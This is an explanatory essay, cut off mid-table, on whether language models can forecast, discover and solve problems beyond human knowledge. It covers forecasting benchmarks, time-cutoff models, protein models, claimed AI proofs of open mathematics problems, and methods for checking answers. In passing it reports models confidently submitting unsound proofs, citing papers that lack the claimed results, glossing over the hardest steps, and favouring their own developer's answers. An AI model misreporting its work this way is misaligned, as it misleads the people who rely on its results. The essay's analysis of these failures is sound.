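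These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to the correlation for pooled expert forecasts. For a single study of emotions and gender, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

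A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice too large. GPT-4 made roughly this mistake, according to the economist Steve Bickley. He adds that averaging its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. The models that predicted AI experiments underestimated large effects instead, so no single correction would work in every field.

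### Forecasting without explaining

A correct prediction may come with no usable explanation. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 77% when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it only on which idea had won, but was 48% when they trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct predictions. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the prediction was right. Luo and colleagues suspect that predictions in neuroscience depend on many weak, intertwined signals, in which case reasoning step by step wouldn't help.

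*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. The models had evidently learned which methods and results go together, but no reader could follow an explanation written backwards.

Scientists can choose their next experiment without an explanation, but without one it is hard to tell when a pattern will stop holding, as with the orbit-predicting models that had not learned Newton's law. Luo and colleagues expect human experts to keep supplying the explanations. They also warn that scientists may abandon a study because a model predicts that it will fail. That study could be the one most worth doing if the model is wrong because the literature is wrong.

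### World events and the limits set by chance

Questions about future elections, prices and wars can test forecasters without hiding past results from them, because nobody can leak a result before the event. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

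ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with the public and with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. When it began in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat every model. In October 2025 they were still ahead, with a Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in late 2026, give or take about a year. Bansal and colleagues cite work showing that models shift their probabilities towards 50% on yes-or-no questions, which worsens their scores.

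Even a perfect forecaster can't get every question right. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and no available information could improve on that estimate. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who knows nothing and says 50% will have an error of 0.25. On such questions, even superhuman knowledge could reduce the error by only 0.04.

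Luo and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. In their example, a table tennis fan can study both players but can't foresee a breeze that deflects the ball. It is usually unclear how much of a forecaster's error comes from each. Meteorologists have greatly improved their forecasts for the coming week, but they can't usefully forecast the weather on a particular day six months ahead, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time. In politics, the best human forecasters may be close to such a limit or far from it. Some forecasts also affect the outcome they predict. For example, a warning of an epidemic may persuade people to take precautions that prevent it.

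### Models that stop in 1930

A model trained only on old text could be tested on discoveries that changed science, instead of on last year's abstracts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. It was the largest such model its developers knew of in April 2026. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough measure of foresight, because new names and words are surprising even when the event itself is not.

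The researchers also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years later. The prompt contained a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For the best solution, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the web did far better, though the models trained on pre-1931 text improved slowly with size.

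Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, including the helicopter and Alan Turing's theoretical computer. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for these tests, so talkie is not yet evidence that a language model can anticipate a major discovery.

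*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was given more help. It was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as radioactive decay. But choosing those observations requires knowing which ones later overturned the old physics. In 1900 they were among many other puzzles, some of which had ordinary explanations.

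Keeping later information out of the training data is also difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because old books can have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. The developers also used Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. Anyone claiming that talkie had predicted something would therefore need to search its training text as well as check its cutoff date.

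### Sequences that nobody wrote

Models of proteins and genomes give the clearest examples of predictions that no person could make unaided. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict missing or following letters, as an ordinary language model does with words. People can't tell from reading the string whether the protein will work.

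With this training alone, ESM-1v, a model from 2021, could predict the effects of many mutations. If it gives a probability of 0.40 to the amino acid normally found at some position and 0.02 to a mutated one, the mutation's score is ln(0.02/0.40) ≈ −3.0. A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation will damage the protein. BrainBench similarly compared the probabilities of two abstracts. The developers checked ESM-1v's scores against 41 sets of laboratory measurements. The model was not trained on any of these, but it did about as well as the best existing methods.

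Other models write new sequences, which laboratories can make and test. ProGen was trained on 280 million protein sequences. In 2023, its developers reported that it had designed new versions of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down the walls of bacteria. Some worked about as well as natural ones, and the sequences of working enzymes were as little as 31.4% identical to any known natural protein. In 2025, researchers used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, with a known virus as a template. Sixteen genomes produced working viruses.

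These successes don't transfer straightforwardly to models of human text, because the training data are so different. A protein sequence results from a very long series of trials in which organisms with badly broken versions tended to leave fewer descendants. Like Brahe's planetary positions, it records something about the world whether or not anyone understands it. A model trained on sequences therefore has no popular misconceptions about lysozyme to copy, whereas an article about lysozyme records what its writers believed, including their mistakes.

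Evolution also limits what models can learn from the sequences. These show what helped organisms survive and reproduce, so they contain much less information about proteins that would be useful in medicine or industry but that no organism needed. A laboratory test can confirm that a designed enzyme works, but it doesn't show why, so biologists still have to find that out.

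## Have language models solved problems that had defeated people?

Most of the evidence on whether language models can solve open problems with checkable answers comes from mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, whether a person or a model wrote it. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and offered cash prizes for some.

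The first prominent claim was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers that mathematicians had already published, and the executive deleted the announcement. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can solve an open problem.

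Stronger claims followed in 2026. They differ in how much people helped and in how far others have confirmed the results.

| Announced | Question | Model | What people contributed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | How many pairs of points can be one unit apart? | Internal OpenAI model | Chose the problem and improved the write-up | Accepted, and since improved |
| July | Can loops cover every line of a network exactly twice? | GPT-5.6 Sol | Wrote a detailed prompt | Checked by computer, assuming some earlier results |
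| September | Can a smoothly flowing fluid reach infinite speed? | Unreleased OpenAI model | Earlier research, with a dispute about credit | Claimed, but not established |
| November | How evenly are the prime numbers spread? | Internal version of Claude | A specialist chose the approach and guided the model | Checked by computer, but not yet explained |

### Points one unit apart

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place $n$ points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. A square grid gives about $2n$, because each point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

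Erdős got more pairs at distance 1 by rescaling the grid. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns every distance of 5 into a distance of 1, which gives about $6n$ pairs. Choosing √325 instead of 5 gives a point far from the edge 24 neighbours, and larger grids allow even better choices.

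This method gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the number of pairs would stay below $n^{1+\delta}$ for all large enough $n$. In 1984, other mathematicians proved an upper limit of roughly $n^{4/3}$, and nobody had significantly improved either bound since. The model disproved the conjecture by showing that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

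Nine mathematicians explain the proof and comment on it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They treat each point $(a, b)$ as the complex number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. One step of length 5 in Erdős's grid is $3 + 4i$, and dividing it by 5 gives $(3+4i)/5$, which is exactly one unit from zero. Each number like this gives almost every point another neighbour at distance 1, so the aim is to find many such numbers without using too many points.

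These numbers come from primes that can be factorised using $i$. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives the unit-length number (3 + 4i)/5. Similarly, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) gives another, and combining primes gives more. But Erdős's method needs more and more primes, which get larger and require a larger grid.

The model's proof keeps the same primes but changes the number system. It uses number fields, systems from algebraic number theory that can include many other roots besides $i$. A field's degree measures its size. In suitable fields, a single ordinary prime splits into more and more factors as the degree rises, so the number of unit-length numbers can grow exponentially.

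A simplified calculation shows why this disproves the conjecture. Suppose a field of degree $d$ gives $n = A^d$ points, each with $B^d$ neighbours at distance 1, where $B$ is greater than 1. Ignoring the factor of one half that avoids counting each pair twice, the number of pairs is

$$A^d \times B^d = n^{1+\log B/\log A}$$

The exponent no longer depends on the degree. If $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1 no matter how many points there were.

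The actual construction works only if the numbers in the field do not become too thinly spread as the degree rises. Golod and Shafarevich had shown decades earlier how to build infinite sequences of fields that meet this condition, and later mathematicians had shown how to make chosen primes split in them. The numbers in such a field form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The proof projects a bounded piece of this grid onto a plane so that the special steps still have length 1.

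### Checking and improving the proof

According to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its answer. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. ScienceAlert reports that OpenAI published the prompt. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the explanation. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, wrote that he was soon convinced the proof was correct.

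The original proof gave no value for $\delta$. Alon and colleagues simplified the argument and got a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, another of the nine, then sharpened every step and raised it to 0.014, within a factor of 24 of the upper limit of 1/3. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) records further refinements by others. Sawin's arrangement reportedly beats the square grid only once there are about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ points, so nobody can draw an example. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof, which assumes two older theorems without proving them.

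### Loops in a network

The cycle double cover conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points joined by lines. In the network formed by a cube's corners and edges, the outlines of the six faces are loops that together pass along every edge exactly twice. According to the conjecture, every finite network has a set of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice, unless it contains a line whose removal would cut one part off from the rest.

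*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) describes the prompt that OpenAI released in July with a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt included instructions to divide the work among up to 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel), not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up. Mathematicians have often seen models avoid open problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. The ceiling argument would predict this avoidance, but the prompt helped the model produce a proof.

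The proof was surprisingly short. *Beyond the Library* also describes a computer-checked version of this one, which relies on some results from earlier papers.

### From single problems to hundreds of papers

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results from its Astra model, which was still unreleased. Three of them solved Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

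The September claim concerned a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mint reported that OpenAI considered the work the most significant advance yet. OpenAI's agents reached their proposed solution in 88 hours, but earlier human research and a later controversy raised the question of what counts as an AI discovery (Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*).

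The claim had not settled the matter by late November. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, lists the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved before that month. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page AI-assisted paper on the same equations. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

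On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is therefore not a reliable count of solved problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below a given number. For a million it gives about 78,627, and the true number is 78,498. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in this estimate to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all these zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the estimate for a million can't be wrong by more than about 550, and similar limits apply to much larger numbers.

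An unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August and failed. Anthropic reported that, during the attempt, the model proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

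One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros lie within a fixed distance of the line but not necessarily on it. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis and of a more general version. He worked with an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

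Alpöge was already a specialist. After graduating from Harvard, he said his dream was to solve this problem (Hindustan Times, *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*). In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar setting for the full problem. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. He admits he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

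The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. On 21 November, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed that the proof was valid and that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks passed the same day. A rewritten version with about 76,000 lines passed on 26 November.

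Two days later, NPR's *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still trying to find out whether it had. By then there was little doubt that the theorem was true, but nobody could explain the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide leaves thirteen steps unproved, although the Lean code covers the whole argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, had not decided whether Alpöge would receive one. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

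### How many problems remained unsolved?

A list of successes doesn't show how often models fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, collected 68 open problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set. Models solved two of them (about 3%) within a fixed budget, and reportedly five (about 7%) across all attempts. Even 3% is impressive for problems that people had left unsolved, but models still fail on most of them.

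Litt points out that the best independent work by AI has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some. OpenAI found its unit-distance proof this way, and did not say in its announcement how many other problems the model failed to solve. Another of the nine mathematicians, Melanie Matchett Wood, warns that published successes also leave out the times when a model wrongly claimed to have a proof.

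This kind of selection explains less of AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, notes that people had long named a proof in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Before the proof, one could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy. Few people expected a proof so soon. The previous month, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

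### Outside mathematics

The evidence is weaker in other sciences. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If it did, experiments could show that the system works, but not how much Claude contributed to the discovery. Measuring that would require comparing what the researchers gave Claude with what it produced.

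Researchers have used models of proteins and genomes to design working enzymes and viruses. These are stronger cases, although the models did not learn from human text.

### What the solved problems have in common

All these mathematical problems have short, precise statements, and a proof settles them whether or not people find the result plausible. A model can therefore try many unpromising ideas, as long as someone can recognise the one that works.

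The unit-distance proof also carried methods from one field into another. Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find it:

- spend a lot of time on the problem
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it
- think it worthwhile to extend his grid to other number fields
- know enough about those fields to see that existing theory could finish the proof

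If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Sawin explains why even the right experts might have given up. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one number field and use more and more of its primes. Every choice of field gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so there is no reason to think from this that a sequence of different fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying fields whose degree stayed within a fixed limit. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

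People had worked on the problem for 80 years, but probably spent most of that time trying to prove a false conjecture. The cycle double cover conjecture had also received plenty of attention. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that a problem's reputation for being hard can discourage people from working on it, so an easy solution goes unnoticed. Neither explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis well, because mathematicians had tried intensively to prove it and nearly all believed it was true.

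### New ideas or new combinations?

Mathematicians disagree about how original the unit-distance proof is. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Bloom considers it a natural but far from trivial extension of Erdős's construction, and notes that it provides no powerful new tools for geometry. Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample in about the same time if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so. Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always makes the idea look obvious.

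Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests a way to measure the difference. Imagine giving an expert hints until they can work out the proof on their own. If the hints contain $k$ bits of information and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible sets of hints. Ten bits would mean about a thousand sets, and 20 bits about a million. Gowers would count a surprising hint as longer, because few people would think to try it.

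His hints for the unit-distance problem are to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert might need a few more, but he thinks the full set of hints would be fairly short because many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that the solution to a related problem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz found without AI, would have needed much longer hints. On this measure, originality is a matter of degree, and a model that can search quickly through short hints can solve some famous problems without any one great insight.

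The unit-distance proof therefore looks more like what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation than skill discovery, which requires a new method. The knowledge needed for the proof was also partly scattered across fields, since number theorists knew the tools and geometers knew the problem. Howlett says the cycle double cover proof likewise combined and extended methods that people had already tried.

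It is less clear how new the methods in the Riemann proof are. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that OpenAI's proof of the weaker hypothesis used many familiar ideas, but that the full proof seems to use "completely different ingredients" (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Alpöge describes one of the ideas in the simpler setting as new, but doesn't make clear whether he or Claude thought of it. So even if the proof contains a new method, it may be hard to tell how much of that method came from the model.

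### Which stage of training was responsible?

These successes can't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out existing ones. Pretraining may have given the models their knowledge of number fields, and reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue a long argument. But when OpenAI announced the unit-distance proof, it said nothing about how it had trained the model, except that it was a general-purpose reasoning model.

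To separate the effects of each stage of training, researchers would need to give the same problem to the base model and to versions from each later stage, with the same prompt and number of attempts. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing power per attempt. That shows the effect of letting a model work for longer, but not the effect of each training stage. Later tests would also need models trained before May 2026, because newer ones may have been trained on the solution.

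GPT-5.6 Sol had up to 64 agents and an instruction to keep going, and a specialist guided Claude. Either model might have failed without this help, so the successes show what models, prompts and people can achieve together. Only the unit-distance proof comes close to showing what a model can do alone.

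## How can an answer be checked when nobody knows the right one?

Checking an answer is often much less work than finding it. To find the prime factors of 1,022,117, you can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reach 1,009, the 169th prime and the first that divides it exactly. Checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. If the two primes have 300 digits each, this search could take about 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Cleverer methods are still too slow, but a computer can multiply the two primes in well under a second.

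Other answers are much harder to check. Suppose someone proposes a route that visits 20 towns and returns to the start. You can confirm that it is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but that doesn't show that it is the shortest of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. A long argument in ordinary language can also contain one false step among hundreds of true ones, and finding it may take as much expertise as writing the argument.

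The available checks, from strongest to weakest, are:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precise statement follows from stated assumptions | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| Running code or an experiment | The answer worked in the cases tried | Whether it works in other cases |
| Expert review | Specialists found no serious error | Whether they missed one |
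| Judgement by other models | The answer looks right to a model | Whether it is right |

### Proofs, programs and experiments

The program Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so people can rely on a proof they don't understand. When Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced over 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He published only the Lean code, and Lean experts expected to know within hours whether it worked.

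However, Lean checks a proof of the statement that someone typed, which may not be the one they meant. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write this as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n with q − p ≤ 2". That is easy to prove, because p and q can be the same prime. Requiring them to be different doesn't help, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. If p is 23 and q is 11, then q − p is 0, so any two different primes larger than n will work if p is the larger one. Lean would accept a short proof of either version, but neither proof would be progress on the twin prime conjecture.

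Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, even if nobody reads the proof. This matters most when a model writes both the statement and the proof. If it tries many versions of a hard theorem, it is most likely to prove the ones that are easy by accident.

Running a program tests an answer directly, but only on the inputs tried. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests. Experiments have a similar limit, since a treatment that helps the patients in one trial may not help others.

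### Expert review

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure for the second round. The organisers recruited 30 specialists, hid the names of the AI systems from them, and had at least two specialists judge each of 39 solutions. An error counted as minor only if the specialist would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without showing anyone the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution.

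The referees often found that a solution explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest ones, so a reader who checked a few steps at random would mostly see sound ones. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the models produced false information even when told explicitly to check their references.

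This kind of review is also slow. The referees met for two days to grade the 39 solutions. At that rate, they would need about 37 days to review the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October, if none had come with a computer-checked proof.

### Models as judges

For UQ, their collection of unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues used models both to choose the questions and to screen the answers. They narrowed down the unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites in three stages:

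1. Fixed rules removed questions that were too new or had too few views or votes, which left 33,916.
2. One model tried to answer each question, and another judged the result. They kept clear, objective questions if the attempt seemed to have at most a 40% chance of being right and experts at most a 70% chance of solving the question. This left 7,685.
3. People chose the final 500, of which 395 were about science or mathematics.

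Models then attempted these questions, and a "validator" made up of further calls to language models screened their answers. It applied three checks in order:

1. Cycle consistency: a model infers from the answer what the question must have been, and compares that with the real question.
2. Facts and logic: a model looks for factual errors, wrong calculations and invalid steps.
3. Correctness: a model judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

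The validator ran each check three times, and a single failure was enough to reject an answer.

To measure how well such screens work, the researchers used 500 model answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers. The percentages they report imply that 65 of the 500 answers were right, and give these counts:

| Screen | Answers accepted | Right answers among them |
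|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 65 (13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt | 445 | 59 (13%) |
| Majority of five models | 328 | 59 (18%) |
| All five models | 84 | 21 (25%) |
| Three-stage validator, two models agreeing | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Claude's approval with the simple prompt told the researchers almost nothing. The layered screen was much more informative.

Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at judging answers to hard questions than at producing them, and that the gap widens as models improve. o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable, because a judge that rejected everything would have been right at least 80% of the time. The best screen was 85.4% accurate, but rejecting all 500 answers would have been 87% accurate. The screen accepted 25% of the right answers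 and only 5.5% of the wrong ones, which is better evidence that it works.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but judged answers less accurately with the simple prompt. Most models also overrated answers from their own developer's models, although the layered version of o3 largely removed this bias. Changing the judge could move a model from first place to near the bottom, so these screens are a poor basis for ranking models.

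Judging also gets worse on the questions where people need it most. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models score right and wrong solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The difference between the scores fell sharply on problems the judge could rarely solve. Many of the wrong solutions that fooled a judge skipped essential steps, a flaw that First Proof's referees had also found.

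Another way to check a proposed solution is to test whether reading it helps a model solve related problems with known answers. The more of these the model solves, the higher the solution scores. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-scoring solution was right 76% of the time, compared with 67% when the model judged solutions directly. But direct judging did better on a set of easier contest problems, which the model could often solve whether or not the solution it had read was right. The method also needs related problems that somebody has solved, and an idea can work on all of those and still fail on the unsolved one.

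### Why most accepted answers can be wrong

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are right, and that a validator accepts 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{18}{18+49} \approx 27\%$$

Accepting all 20 right answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to only 29%. Accepting 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5% would raise it to 79%. Nie and colleagues therefore prioritised rejecting wrong answers, even if that meant rejecting some right ones too.

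Their best screen accepted far fewer right answers than the one in this example. If 2% of answers were right, only about 8% of those it accepted would be right. In practice, people confirmed answers to only 10 of the 91 unsolved questions they could judge, or 11%. The true share may be higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to confirm a right one. Six of those ten questions were mathematical.

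In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, with 88 answers accepted by the validator, but people had confirmed none of them. The answers may have been wrong, or nobody may have finished checking them.

### When the right response is "I don't know"

Checking would be easier if models reported when they couldn't answer. In First Proof's own tests before the February round, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

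In October, the project introduced negative scores, so that a system would score higher by leaving a problem unanswered than by getting it wrong. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. It apparently answered the other three too, since reviewers assessed the citations in ten Astra solutions. Every submission from a system built on the open model Kimi K3 contained major errors. A penalty for wrong answers can help only if a system can tell which of its proofs are unsound.

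Those problems had known solutions, but Noever and McKee (2024), in *The Impossible Test*, used 675 questions that they considered unanswerable at the time, such as whether there is always a prime between consecutive square numbers. Models could choose "I don't know" or one of several wrong answers. The best models chose "I don't know" 62% to 68% of the time. GPT-4 did so on 36% of the harder questions but only 20% of the easier ones, which suggests that it was more likely to guess when a question looked manageable. These models are now old. A program that always chose "I don't know" would get a perfect score, even after somebody had solved some of the problems, and newer models would make this weakness worse.

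A model could instead state how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers usually test such estimates against known answers, but *Position* (2026), a critique of these methods, points out that the result depends on how they mark the model's answers. Some count an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, while others ask another language model. Marking mistakes distort the comparison between methods. An unsolved question has no reference answer, so researchers can't test the model's estimate this way.

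### Questions without an accepted check

For questions such as how much a fish's suffering should count, one proposal is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one step in a 200-step argument is false, the opponent can point it out, and the judge only has to check that step. But the judge may not recognise a subtle mistake, and the better debater may be defending the wrong answer.

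Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones that are easier to answer. Anatomists can find out whether fish have nerves that detect injury, and an experiment can show whether an injured fish behaves differently after a painkiller, but neither result determines how much a fish's suffering should count. Whether a plan to store nuclear waste for 10,000 years will work depends partly on geology, which scientists can measure, and partly on how people will live by then, which nobody can check in time. Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on 20 smaller ones, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

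There is some evidence that models can improve one another's work in mathematics. The best system in First Proof's second round had a council of three chatbots criticise and improve ChatGPT's answers. In the third round, a version of that system built on GPT-6 Astra solved nine problems, two more than Astra alone. But it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra, so the extra computing may explain some of the gain. The organisers also knew the answers had improved only because experts graded them. A test of debate also needs known answers, so success in one would not show that debate leads to the right answer on a moral question.

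Agreement among models is weak evidence even when a question has a definite answer. In Nie and colleagues' test, all five models approved 84 answers, and 63 of those were wrong. Models learn from much of the same text, so they can share its mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of giving a particular wrong answer. If their errors are independent, all five will give it only 0.03% of the time. If they all learned it from the same source, all five could give it 20% of the time, and asking the other four would add no evidence. Five models that agree about the moral weight of fish may only be repeating what most of their training text assumes.

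## Must a system have goals to become more competent?

A proof checker can confirm a proof, but something has to find the proof first. People who find proofs usually want to find them, and that desire guides what they try next. If a machine has to work the same way, it may need goals of its own to get far beyond human knowledge. But the word "goal" has several meanings, and a system can have goals in some of these senses and not in others.

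### Four meanings of "goal"

- Training loss is the number that training reduces, such as the error in predicting the next word.
- Search means comparing possible answers or moves and keeping the one with the best score.
- Task pursuit means acting, observing the result and adjusting the next action until a set task is finished.
- Lasting aims are outcomes that a system works towards across different tasks, whether or not anyone has asked for them.

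| | Chess engine in a match | Weather model |
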